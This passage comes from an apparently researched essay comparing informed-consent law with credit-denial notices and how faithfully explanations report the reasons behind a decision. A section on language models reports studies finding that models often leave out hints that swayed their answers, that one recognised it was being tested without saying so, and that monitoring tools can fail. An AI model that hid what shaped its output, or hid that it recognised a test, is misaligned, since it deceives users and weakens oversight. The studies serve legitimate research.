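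Under the reasonable-patient standard, Canterbury had a strong argument. He had back pain, and he would probably have wanted to know that one patient in a hundred ended up paralysed. But a 1% risk is not decisive in itself, because a patient whose spine was already deteriorating might reasonably consider it minor.

Montgomery's case shows that the size of a risk can depend on which event is counted. The Scottish judges focused on grave injury to the baby. The evidence put the risk of nerve damage to the arm at about 0.2% in cases of shoulder dystocia, and of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped cord at less than 0.1%. If those figures apply only once the shoulders have stuck, the risks before labour were about a tenth as large, or roughly 1 in 5,000 for nerve damage and under 1 in 10,000 for cerebral palsy or death. McLellan had those numbers in mind when she called the danger very small.

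The UK Supreme Court assessed the risk of shoulder dystocia itself, which was 9–10%. Shoulder dystocia is an emergency for the mother even if the baby is unharmed. About 11% of such births cause heavy bleeding and 3.8% cause the most severe kind of tear, and staff may have to push the baby back in or cut through a joint in the mother's pelvis. A planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby, so the risk of shoulder dystocia was clearly material. The court concluded that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", since it also depends on the alternatives and on what the patient hopes to gain.

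McLellan testified that she did not mention the risk because she expected most women who knew of it to choose surgery. Under *Bolam* this was a clinical reason for silence that other doctors shared, but under the reasonable-patient standard it was close to an admission that the risk mattered.

The reasonable-patient standard is hard for doctors to apply because they have to predict what a court will later think significant, and consultations are short. The judges in *Montgomery* accepted that the new rule made lawsuits less predictable, but they thought respect for patients' dignity justified this.

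### What a claimant must prove

Most patients have no claim even when the doctor should have said more. According to Cohen, an American patient must establish four things: that the doctor failed to disclose a risk that the governing standard required him to disclose, that the risk materialised, that the patient (or a prudent person in the patient's position) would have decided differently with proper disclosure, and that no exception, such as an emergency, applied.

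If a hundred patients have a laminectomy without being told of the 1% risk of paralysis, all of them lose the chance to weigh it, but on average only one is paralysed. The other 99 cannot sue for not being warned. The paralysed patient must show that the operation caused the paralysis. At Canterbury's trial in 1968, Spence blamed the original spinal condition, as Valley News recounts. The patient must also show that, if warned, they would have refused an operation that offered pain relief and that their surgeon recommended.

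The D.C. Circuit made that last step harder for some patients. The judges doubted that people who had already been injured would honestly say, or even know, what they would have decided beforehand, so they asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. This test protects doctors from hindsight. But a patient with unusual reasons for refusing can lose because a jury thinks a sensible person would have gone ahead, even though the same judges had said that patients may refuse treatment for any reason that appeals to them.

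British courts ask what the actual patient would have chosen, but this did not help Montgomery at first. She testified, unchallenged, that she would have asked for a caesarean if she had known the risk. The trial judge did not accept this, partly because he thought the danger of grave harm was minimal and McLellan would have kept recommending a vaginal birth. The Supreme Court disagreed, relying heavily on McLellan's own statement that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean, which is evidence few claimants can expect from the doctor they are suing.

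McCulloch's family would also have failed on causation, because both Scottish courts held that they had not proved that any negligence caused his death, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the appeal. Courts have occasionally been less strict about causation. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. The patient could prove only that she would have postponed the operation. She might have accepted the same risk later, but a majority of the House of Lords still allowed her claim.

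Credit applicants don't face this problem in the same form, because a lender breaks ECOA by sending an inadequate notice, whether or not a better one would have changed anything. Terry Fischl won his appeal even though he had already borrowed the money for his BMW elsewhere.

### Exceptions, signatures and fixed lists

In an emergency, a doctor may treat a patient without explaining first, though the D.C. Circuit expected the doctor to try to reach a relative if there was time. Doctors may also withhold a risk if hearing about it would seriously harm the patient's health. This "therapeutic exception" could easily defeat the duty to explain, since bad news upsets most people. Both the D.C. Circuit and the UK Supreme Court therefore ruled that a doctor may not use it just because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor favours. The D.C. Circuit also put the burden of producing evidence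 for an exception on the doctor.

Patients can also decline the information. The UK Supreme Court compared those who do to people who ignore the leaflet in a box of medicine. A doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who clearly doesn't want to, but has to judge whether that is really what the patient wants.

A signed consent form helps a doctor prove that some discussion took place, but it usually does not settle whether the discussion was adequate. Canterbury's mother signed one at the hospital after the operation was over. In *Montgomery*, the judges said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "routinely demanding" a signature. A form can also count against the doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey case that Cohen discusses, two urologists operated without knowing that the consent form named a colleague of theirs instead. The state's supreme court held that a patient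 has the right to know who will operate, and allowed claims against all three.

Texas tried to make the duty more predictable. Its courts had recognised a duty of reasonable disclosure in *Wilson v. Scott* in 1967, citing *Salgo* and *Natanson*. Ten years later the legislature created the Texas Medical Disclosure Panel, with six doctors and three lawyers, to decide in advance what doctors should tell patients. The panel's List A names the procedures that require disclosure and the risks to disclose for each, while List B names the procedures that require none.

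A Texas doctor who discloses the List A risks on a properly signed form gets a legal presumption of having done enough. A doctor who omits them is presumed not to have done enough, unless there was an emergency or another good reason. Either side can try to rebut the presumption against it. For procedures on neither list, the ordinary law applies.

The lists are useful because surgeons know what to disclose and cannot defend saying too little by arguing that colleagues would have said less. But the panel has to write for a typical patient, so a list that treats an eye operation the same way for everyone would miss what mattered to the Australian woman with one good eye. The Texas lists go further than the sample reasons in Regulation B because they specify which risks to disclose, while a lender still has to work out which reasons apply.

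### When an AI tool shaped the advice

These patients complained that their doctors had not told them about a danger or an alternative, and none sued because the doctor had concealed the reasoning behind the advice. A surgeon who recommends an operation because of a lecture he or she only partly remembers must disclose the same risks as one who has read every clinical trial.

British doctors do have to give some reasons for their advice. In *Montgomery*, the judges said that McLellan should have set out the case for each option and then explained why she thought a vaginal birth was medically preferable. This requires doctors to justify their advice but not to recount how they reached it, so a doctor could give a good medical justification without mentioning that software suggested the answer.

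In Cohen's main example, a doctor recommends that a man with prostate cancer have his prostate removed instead of having the tumour monitored. She explains the operation and its risks, including impotence and incontinence, but does not tell him that the recommendation came from an AI system that analysed his age, tumour size and medical records. Cohen tentatively concludes that in most such cases an American doctor would not be liable for not mentioning the AI.

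Cohen reasons that doctors draw on many sources, such as journals, training and their last thirty patients, and no court expects them to list these. If AI is one more source, even a reasonable patient would probably not need to hear about it. He then tests several analogies that might support a duty to disclose.

Using AI in medical care can be compared to using a substitute surgeon. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's supreme court required a patient's consent before a non-doctor performed significant parts of an operation. The comparison is strongest if the doctor adopts the AI's recommendation automatically, and weak if she weighs it against other evidence. Most such cases also concern who performed surgery rather than who made a diagnosis.

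A doctor's reliance on AI can also be compared to inexperience. Wisconsin's supreme court held in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996) that a surgeon's limited experience with a difficult brain operation was material to the patient's consent. If a general practitioner could not make a specialist's diagnosis without the software, a patient might want to know that too. But most American courts have refused to require doctors to volunteer their qualifications.

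Cases about financial interests come closest to addressing the doctor's reasoning. In *Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without revealing that he planned to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose personal interests that may affect his medical judgement. Cohen thinks this rule would fit a hospital that adopted AI to cut costs better than one that adopted it to improve care. The court made the doctor's motives material because they might conflict with the patient's interests, and a tool designed only to find the right treatment creates no such conflict.

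Deciding what to disclose is harder when the system is opaque. A patient would surely want to know if a doctor had chosen the treatment with a Magic 8-Ball, the fortune-telling toy. Cohen answers that a doctor can have good evidence that a tool works without knowing how, as with aspirin, and that most doctors rely on regulators' approval of drugs without studying the trials. On this view, a doctor should disclose the use of an opaque tool if nobody has adequately tested it, because the patient then bears a risk that the doctor cannot estimate. That seems right, but Cohen also asks why a state that wants tools tested would rely on consent lawsuits when it could require the tests.

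The duty is clearer if the patient asks. A doctor who falsely denies using AI could face a claim, though Cohen notes that few patients know to ask. The UK Supreme Court made the same criticism of the old *Sidaway* rule, noting that patients who know least are the least able to ask the right question.

Even a duty to mention AI would not make these claims easy to win. The prostate patient already knew about the risk of incontinence. If he suffers it, he must show that he would have refused the operation had he also known about the software, which will be difficult if his own doctor agreed with the software's recommendation. His case is strongest if the tool made an error and its unreliability was the undisclosed risk.

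The patient has an even weaker claim to learn how the system reached its output. In *Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Communications*, Ward explained to state legislators in 2024 that Wisconsin now uses a reasonable-doctor standard and exempts "detailed information that in all probability a patient would not understand". That exemption would probably cover most accounts of how a model works. *McCulloch* points the same way in Britain, since a tool that helps a doctor narrow ten treatments to four would be helping with a step that the judges left to professional opinion. A patient who loses his prostate on a model's advice may not be entitled to the principal reasons for that advice, even though someone refused a credit card by a model is entitled to the principal reasons for the refusal.

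### What state laws add

Some state laws now require disclosure of medical AI, mostly when patients deal with the software directly. California's Assembly Bill 3030 (2024) requires clinics and doctors' offices to add a disclaimer to messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them, and to explain how to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The prostate patient would get no disclaimer, because his doctor gave him the advice herself.

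Utah's 2024 law covered more occupations. It required anyone in a state-regulated occupation, including health care, to disclose prominently that they were using generative AI to provide a service. Legislators narrowed the requirement in 2025 to high-risk interactions.

Texas Senate Bill 1188 (2025) comes much closer to Cohen's question. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations on treatment based on a patient's records, to tell their patients so. A Texas doctor in Cohen's example would have to mention the system, but she would not have to say what it recommended, whether she had overruled it or which facts about the patient had mattered.

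In *Informed Consent, Redefined* (2025), Kondrup, a computer science student, worries that consent is becoming a checkbox, since patients often don't know that AI has influenced their care and could not easily understand it if they did. Kondrup favours making doctors disclose higher-risk systems but not low-impact ones, which would spare patients a notice about every scheduling program. It would also depart from how courts have treated risk since *Canterbury*, because a regulator would classify the tool in advance, while a court asks what mattered to the patient making the decision.

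## Whether the stated reason is the one that decided

A lender can give a specific reason that had nothing to do with its decision, and the applicant cannot tell this from the letter. Suppose a lender refuses a woman because of the neighbourhood she lives in, but tells her that her income was too low. If she earns little, she will probably believe it. The explanation is plausible because it makes sense to her, but it is not faithful because it does not report what the decision depended on. It is also a rationalisation, a justification that someone makes up after the decision. Rationalisations are occasionally true by luck, but the person offering one has not checked it against the decision.

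A scoring model produces only a number, so the lender always has to work out the reasons for a refusal afterwards. There is nothing wrong with that, as long as the lender derives the reasons from the model rather than from what applicants are likely to accept.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that Congress's plan to deter discrimination depends on faithful notices, since a lender could otherwise discriminate and state an innocuous reason. The paper also argues that faithfulness is an incomplete standard, because readers can interpret a bare list of factors as several different claims about the model.

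### Scorecards and interactions

With a points scorecard, a lender that has chosen its benchmark can find each factor's effect by subtraction. Each effect has only one value, because the points an applicant loses on one factor don't depend on her scores on the others.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same subtraction works for any additive model, including one in which an input's effect rises steeply and then levels off. All six authors worked for the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on their procedure.

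Many machine-learning models are not additive, because their inputs interact. High credit utilisation might be a bad sign in someone with a short credit history but mean little in someone with a long one. Part of the applicant's score then comes from the combination, and subtraction doesn't show how much of that part to attribute to each factor. Nair and colleagues note that this problem arises even in a model with two inputs and one interaction.

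LIME, a popular method, avoids the difficulty by fitting a simple additive model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant and taking the reasons from the simple model. Nair and colleagues reject LIME when the refused applicant is far from anyone the lender would approve, because the simple model does not fit well over that distance.

### Averaging over every order

Their own method, called baseline Shapley, adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It treats the factors in a credit application as the players and calculates how much each one contributed to a refusal.

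The lender first groups related inputs into factors it could name in a letter, so several measures of credit history might become one factor. It then picks a reference, the profile of an applicant it would approve. The refused applicant has a higher estimated risk of default than the reference, and the method divides that gap among the factors. Nair and colleagues measure the gap in log odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7.

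Next, the lender turns the reference into the refused applicant by switching one factor at a time, and records how much the model's output rises at each step. Because of interactions, the rise can depend on which factors have already been switched. The lender therefore repeats the exercise for every possible order and averages the results. With two factors there are two orders, and the share of factor 1 is

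½[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½[f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

where f is the model's output in log odds, D marks the declined applicant's values and A the approved reference's. With three factors there are six orders, and each factor goes first in two of them, second in two and last in two. The shares always add up to the whole gap. The lender then names the factors with the largest shares as its principal reasons.

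This method requires little computing when there are few factors. The lender runs the model once for each combination of old and new values, which means four runs for two factors, eight for three and 64 for six. The method uses the actual model, so the CFPB's earlier concern about approximate models does not apply to it in the same way as it does to LIME.

Most of those runs score people who don't exist, such as someone with the applicant's missed payments and the reference's credit cards. Grouping related inputs rules out some impossible combinations. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) keep an applicant's card balance, limit and utilisation together, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo team. But a share for the whole group does not show which of the three to put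 in the letter, so the lender would still have to decide whether to write that the balance was too high or the limit too low.

### The factor that drops off the list

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which baseline Shapley leaves out the most useful reasons. An applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation, which together add 4 to her log odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. She also has a delinquency (a seriously late payment), which adds 3 whatever her other features are, and many recent inquiries, which add 2.5. Her log odds are therefore 9.5 above the reference.

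When the lender switches her credit history and utilisation, the first switch adds nothing and the second adds 4, whichever factor comes first. Each factor therefore averages 2 over all orders. The delinquency still contributes 3 and the inquiries 2.5, so a notice with two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries.

Yet correcting her utilisation alone would lower her score by 4, since the combination would be gone. Correcting either factor in the notice alone would lower it by less. If the pass mark were 3.5 below her score, correcting the utilisation would get her approved, while correcting just the delinquency or just the inquiries would not. And if the utilisation figure were a credit bureau's mistake, the notice would give her no reason to look for it.

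Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking factors by how much each correction would help on its own also fails. Suppose the model instead adds 4 points if the applicant has a short history, high utilisation or both. If she has both, correcting only one leaves her score unchanged, so the notice would list neither factor, even though together they account for all 4 points. Baseline Shapley handles this case better, assigning 2 points to each factor.

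Whether the notice in the original example is faithful depends on what it means. If it means that the refusal depended on the named factors, correcting them should lower the applicant's score a lot. If it means that those factors were enough to make her a bad risk, her score should stay high even if everything else were fine. The table gives the results of both tests for three possible notices.

| Factors named | Fall in score if she corrected only these | Score above the reference if only these were bad |
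|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 7 | 3 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 4 | 4 |

The best notice names delinquency and either utilisation or credit history if we judge by corrections, but it is the one baseline Shapley picks if we judge by what is enough to make her a bad risk. Researchers call the formal versions of these tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They prove that each can also conflict in this way with a third test, which checks whether the shares predict changes in the model's output.

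They conclude that no single test is correct and that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. For credit notices, they find arguments on both sides. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points in full against both factors. But Congress wanted notices to help people improve their applications and correct mistakes, which favours highlighting the utilisation. Regulation B does not settle the matter, because it doesn't explain how to rank two factors with a joint effect.

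A lender could avoid part of the problem by naming the combination, as in "high utilisation with a short credit history". The CFPB's comments do not obviously forbid this, and in the example the combination would be the largest single item, at 4. Naming combinations would become unwieldy with a model that combines dozens of inputs.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by the non-profit research centre FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, reports an early test of explanation tools on credit models. It covered tools from seven companies as well as free ones. One check was to change the inputs that a tool had identified and see whether the model's prediction moved as expected. Some tools did well, but none was best for every model and every task. A tool that passes this check has found inputs that affect the model's prediction. In the example above all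 four factors matter, so every notice in the table lists only real causes, and the check would not show which of them to call principal.

### Which approved applicant to compare with

The reference profile an applicant is compared with matters as much as the method of dividing responsibility for the denial among the inputs. Nair and colleagues say lenders commonly use a profile with excellent values on every input, and they suggest that a more typical profile, such as the median on each input, would be more reasonable. Their own illustration used the 75th percentile. They also discuss using the closest point at which the applicant would have passed, which would show the smallest changes she needs to make. However, the lender only estimates that point, and each applicant would have a different benchmark, which could be awkward to explain to customers.

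Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference point close to the pass mark. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, and a comparison with an almost perfect applicant includes shortcomings that many successful applicants share. The average among people who barely passed fits this argument better than the CFPB's other benchmark, the average among all applicants, but both are equally lawful.

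Even if everyone agreed to compare refused applicants with people who barely passed, someone would still have to choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov examined this choice in a simulation, where they could compare their model with the true risk of default. They generated 300,000 credit records, trained a machine-learning model on some of them, and set it to refuse the riskiest 20%. They repeated the exercise five times. Each time, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had just passed, using baseline Shapley with six groups of inputs.

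Replacing a comparison group of 50 randomly chosen people with the 50 whose records most resembled the applicant's changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason much more than the model's errors did.

The effect on actual letters would probably be smaller. The CFPB advises lenders to give no more than four reasons, which can be in any order, so swapping the top two might not change which reasons appear. But some lists would differ. Sudjianto and Burakov describe one simulated applicant, whom they picked because the change was unusually large. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000.

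Compared with random people who had just passed, the applicant differed mainly in the delinquency, which accounted for 1.87 of a gap of 1.76. (A share can exceed the whole gap because favourable factors offset it.) Use of credit cards and similar accounts counted slightly in the applicant's favour, at −0.07, because the comparison group was also using 53% of its limits on average. The main reason changed when the same applicant, refused by the same model, was compared with the people with the most similar records. They had all been delinquent too but were using only 27% of their limits, so the delinquency's share fell to 0.61 and the share for use of credit rose to 1.14.

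A lender that used the random group and stated two reasons would have named the delinquency and the age of the applicant's credit file, whose oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built their simulation so that, among people with high utilisation, those with young files were safer, and the model had learned this. "Length of credit history" would therefore accurately name a factor that counted against the applicant. But lenders don't have to say how a factor counted, so the applicant would almost certainly think 24 years was too short. The simulation shows that a lender can name the right factor and still mislead the applicant, though it is not evidence that old files count against real applicants.

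A lender could lawfully compare applicants with the most similar people only if the results were "substantially similar" to those of the CFPB's two benchmarks. That is hard to argue when the leading reason changed in a third of cases. But the similar people had also barely passed, and comparing applicants with others like them seems a sensible way to find out what made the difference.

A reason can also be faithful without showing that the factor made the applicant a worse risk. Sudjianto and Burakov found that use of revolving credit accounted for 0.42 of the average gap between refused applicants and the random comparison group. But once the rest of the record was known, learning about an applicant's revolving credit raised the estimated log odds of default by only 0.19 on average, because missed payments and inquiries already carried some of the same information. A notice would still be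 right to name the factor, since it reports what the model scored. An applicant who wants to know whether the factor made her less likely to repay needs a different calculation.

All of this concerns cases where a model alone refuses the loan. If a loan officer looks at the model's score and then decides, even a perfect explanation of the model may leave out the reason for the refusal.

### Models that people can read

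Some lenders could avoid estimating reasons by using a model simple enough to read. Their staff could then see from the formula exactly how each input counts, and an auditor could check their work. O'Shaughnessy suggests that the notice rules may already push lenders towards such models, as well as creating a market for software that produces compliant reasons.

A formula that anyone can read may still contain an interaction. Suppose part of a model's score is 2 × missed payments × utilisation. The applicant has missed three payments and uses 80% of her limits, while the reference has missed one and uses 20%. The applicant scores 4.8 on this part and the reference scores 0.4, a gap of 4.4. Under the formula that Nair and colleagues derive for this kind of model, missed payments account for 2.0 of the gap and utilisation for 2.4, so utilisation is the leading reason.

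If the reference is instead another approved applicant, who has missed no payments but uses 50% of her limits, the gap is 4.8. Missed payments account for 3.9 of it and utilisation for 0.9. The order of the two reasons has reversed, even though nothing about the model is hidden and the arithmetic is simple.

A lender could go further and allow only additive models. There would be no joint effects, and each factor would have a definite effect on the score relative to any given benchmark. The lender would still have to choose the benchmark, as it does with ordinary scorecards. The model might also be less accurate. An additive model cannot treat a short credit history as harmless by itself but risky in combination with high utilisation. It has to deduct the same number of points from everyone with a short history, including people who hardly use their cards. The lender may therefore refuse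 some people whom a more accurate model would have approved, even though the explanation they receive is clear and faithful.

How often that happens depends on how much interactions help predict default in the lender's own data. If they help little, the case for an additive model is strong, because the lender gives up almost no accuracy to get reasons it can defend.

### Language models that explain themselves

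A lender can ask a language model to assess an application and then to explain its assessment, which seems like an easier solution. The explanation will usually be fluent and specific. Researchers have tested whether such explanations reflect the model's actual reasons, mostly using exam-style questions instead of credit files.

Researchers typically give a model a question with a misleading hint, such as a remark that somebody thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the hint but not without it, the hint changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check both the reasoning and the answer that the user sees.

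In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those models are now old, but researchers have since found the same problem in other models.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one time in eight for someone who also read the reasoning. In only 0.5% of cases, the answer mentioned the hint but the reasoning did not.

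These figures probably overstate how often the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence, because the study counted keywords that referred to the hint. A model could write that it was ignoring the hint, follow it anyway, and still be counted as having acknowledged it.

How researchers score the texts can change the results considerably. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that a Claude model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a system that relied partly on matching words rated 82.6% as faithful. They disagreed most about hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. The study also found that models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking. Nobody has shown this with credit decisions, but if the same holds there, a model might be least likely to mention the influences a regulator would most want to know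 about, such as a manager's note that the bank would rather not lend to this customer.

Another approach is to skip the model's own account and examine the numbers inside it while it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic translates those numbers into English. One copy of the model turns a set of numbers into a description, and a second copy is trained to recover the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together, on the theory that a description good enough to recover the numbers must contain much of the information in them.

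The researchers used the translations to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested but did not mention it, and they checked these findings with other methods. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the translations also helped them trace an early version's habit of answering English questions in other languages to particular training data.

However, the training rewards descriptions from which the numbers can be recovered and doesn't directly reward true ones, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment along these lines with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters started the translator off with implausible statements about what the model was thinking. After training, the numbers could be recovered from its statements almost as well as from a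 normal translator's, but 99.3% of the statements were still implausible. Nobody would start a translator that way in practice, and the same experiments found some resistance to milder interference. Still, they show that accurate recovery of the numbers is weak evidence that the English is true. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where people can try these tools, warns users that the translations can be wrong.

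In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that translating internal activity into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey adds that the work has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems that way. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

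A lender that let a language model write its own denial letters would therefore be sending out unchecked statements. The lender could check them as the researchers did. If a letter gives low income as the reason, the lender can raise the income, leave the rest of the file unchanged, and see whether the model still denies the application. This would catch a made-up reason, but like any test that changes one factor at a time, it would have trouble with interactions between factors.

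### Doctors and loan officers

People are not very good at identifying what decided their choices either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the stockings and never mentioned position, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered.

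The stockings experiment used essentially the same method as the one with the hints, and it also found that something that changed the choice was missing from the explanation. An experienced surgeon may have much better insight into a medical judgement than people have into a choice of stockings. But a loan officer who disliked an applicant could sincerely believe that the problem was her short time in her job. GMAC's credit supervisor had detailed reasons for refusing Terry Fischl a car loan, but the judges could not find out whether those reasons had influenced him at the time.

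A lender can rerun its credit model on the same application with a different surname and see whether the decision changes. It can do this as often as it likes, at almost no cost, but it can't have a loan officer make a past decision again under the same conditions. A lender that uses a model therefore has much less excuse for giving a reason that made no difference. Some defenders of AI argue only that it would be odd to hold a model to a standard no loan officer has ever met, which is true but leaves out this difference.

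Consent law, by contrast, requires doctors to justify their advice, not to recount how they reached it. A patient can ask another doctor whether the justification is sound, but a refused credit applicant can't get a second opinion on whether the reason in her letter was the real one, because only the lender has the model.

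## How much of what people receive is boilerplate

A lender's reason for refusing credit can be true of the applicant and still be boilerplate, if it is equally true of everyone else the lender refuses. The test is whether the wording would change if only one fact that ought to matter about the recipient were different.

The answer often depends on which fact changes, as it does for these two reasons for refusing credit and two descriptions of surgical risk.

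| Wording | A change that would alter it | A change that would not |
|---|---|---|
| "Insufficient credit history" | She has 20 years of well-kept accounts | She has one new account instead of none |
| "Balances too high relative to limits" | She pays off most of her card debt | She uses 95% of her limits instead of 75% |
| "Risks include bleeding, infection and death" | Almost none, short of cancelling the surgery | He is 80 instead of 30, or has a different operation |
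| "Three in a hundred of my diabetic patients need another operation" | He does not have diabetes, or chooses another surgeon | His diabetes is mild instead of severe |

The phrases in credit denial notices depend on what kind of problem the applicant has but not on how bad it is. They are still useful, because someone who reads that her balances are too high knows which accounts to look at and can check the claim against her latest statements.

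The list of surgical risks is almost entirely boilerplate. Patients benefit from knowing that an operation can kill, but the list won't help them compare two operations or two surgeons.

This test requires more than one document, because the hospital may print the surgeon's figure of "three in a hundred" on everyone's form, even though it looks personal. The test involves comparing several patients' forms or, with a lender's model, changing the application and seeing whether the reasons change. A false text can also pass the test if the lender invents a different reason for each applicant.

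### Precise stock phrases and empty detail

Standard wording can carry a lot of information if the lender chooses it carefully. The CFPB's sample form lists 23 reasons, and a lender that ticks between one and four of them has 10,902 possible combinations without adding any wording of its own.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Regulatory requirements related to adverse action notifications* (2025) describes a July 2025 webinar in which examiners from the Minneapolis and Chicago Federal Reserve Banks had lenders practice choosing the reasons to give for denying credit. In one exercise, a bank refuses a customer because her debts are too large a share of her income. The correct reason was a stock phrase, "excessive obligations in relation to income". The longer "income insufficient for creditor's internal standards or policies" was wrong because she could not tell from it what the standards were.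 In another exercise, a bank refuses a customer because a different lender has written off his unpaid credit card debt. None of the printed reasons fitted, so the bank had to add "charge-off" itself.

Lenders can also write their own reasons that are as vague as any on a form. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against giving "purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" as a reason.

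An explanation can be unique to its recipient and still be useless. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked graduate students to explain the results of an AI tool that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. One student used SHAP, a popular program that applies Shapley's method, and printed its raw numbers for the image's top row of pixels. Those numbers would differ for almost every patient, so they were not boilerplate, but no patient or nurse could have understood them.

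One of the better explanations given to a patient included the scan's finding of a serious form of the disease, a brief description of what was happening in the eye, and a recommendation for urgent care from a specialist. Everyone with the same result could receive the same sentences, which is acceptable because the result was the fact that mattered most.

### What examiners found in credit notices

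Examiners find boilerplate in credit denial notices. In the 2025 webinar, they said lenders frequently fail to give accurate or sufficiently specific reasons, citing "credit score below bank policy" and "outside of risk tolerance" as examples. A bank could send either phrase to everyone it refuses. The examiners did not say how many notices had this problem.

Many other violations concern missing or late information. *A View from the Field* (Exum, 2020) reviewed the most common violations in Federal Reserve examinations since 2012. Lenders often left out the applicant's credit score, the range of possible scores, or the details of the credit bureau. These failures had become more common since an earlier review, partly because the duty to disclose scores began only in August 2011. Examiners were still finding missing scores in 2025. Some lenders wrongly thought they had to disclose a score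 only if it was the main reason for the refusal.

Notice violations were also among those the Federal Reserve cited most often in 2023. But Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Compliance Violations in 2023* (2024) describes the common violation as failing to send the notice within 30 days. Some staff thought a telephone call was enough. A bank that makes this mistake might still give excellent reasons in the letters it does send.

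The CFPB looked more directly at the quality of the reasons when it examined car lenders that used machine-learning models, some with more than a thousand inputs. According to its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), the lenders had not checked whether their method of choosing reasons produced accurate ones. Examiners told them to test it, and the lenders later submitted reports of their tests. The CFPB did not say how many of the reasons were wrong. It also does not name the lenders and may write "institutions" when it means only one, so nobody outside the agency can tell how widespread the problem was.

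In November 2023 the CFPB entered into a consent order with a major bank. The compliance company Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023) reports that the agency had accused the bank of, among other things, failing to give applicants an accurate and adequate statement of its specific reasons for denying them credit.

These findings show that bad notices recur, but not what share of notices are bad. They may also overrepresent problems that are easy to detect. An examiner can tell from the letter and a calendar that a notice was late or lacked a score, but needs the applicant's file, and sometimes the model, to discover that a reason was false.

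Mortgage lenders also report their reasons for refusals to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, choosing from broad categories such as credit history, collateral and "other". Even an exact count of "other" would be weak evidence of boilerplate in the notices, because a lender may report "other" when it gave the applicant a precise reason, or "credit history" when its notice was vague.

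### What researchers check in consent forms

Hospital consent forms vary, but often for reasons unrelated to the patient. Menon and colleagues explain that committees at each hospital set the wording, so forms for the same procedure can differ between hospitals. Within one hospital, two very different patients may sign the same form.

Researchers can check whether a form is complete more easily than whether it suits the patient. *Readability and Content Assessment of Informed Consent Forms for Medical Procedures*, a Croatian study, used a checklist of 11 items. Six covered the procedure, its risks, its benefits, the alternatives, their risks and benefits, and the risks and benefits of no treatment. The other five covered names, signatures, the date, the hospital and a statement that someone had explained the procedure.

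A checklist like this can reveal a serious omission, such as a form that never mentions alternatives, but it cannot detect boilerplate. A hospital could satisfy all 11 items with one printed page that it gives to every gallbladder patient, changing only the names and dates.

*Formal Quality and Compliance of Informed Consent Forms*, a Spanish study, describes a more demanding standard, under which the form should include risks related to the patient's own characteristics as well as the typical risks of the procedure. A printed form can meet that standard only if somebody adds the patient's own risks to it.

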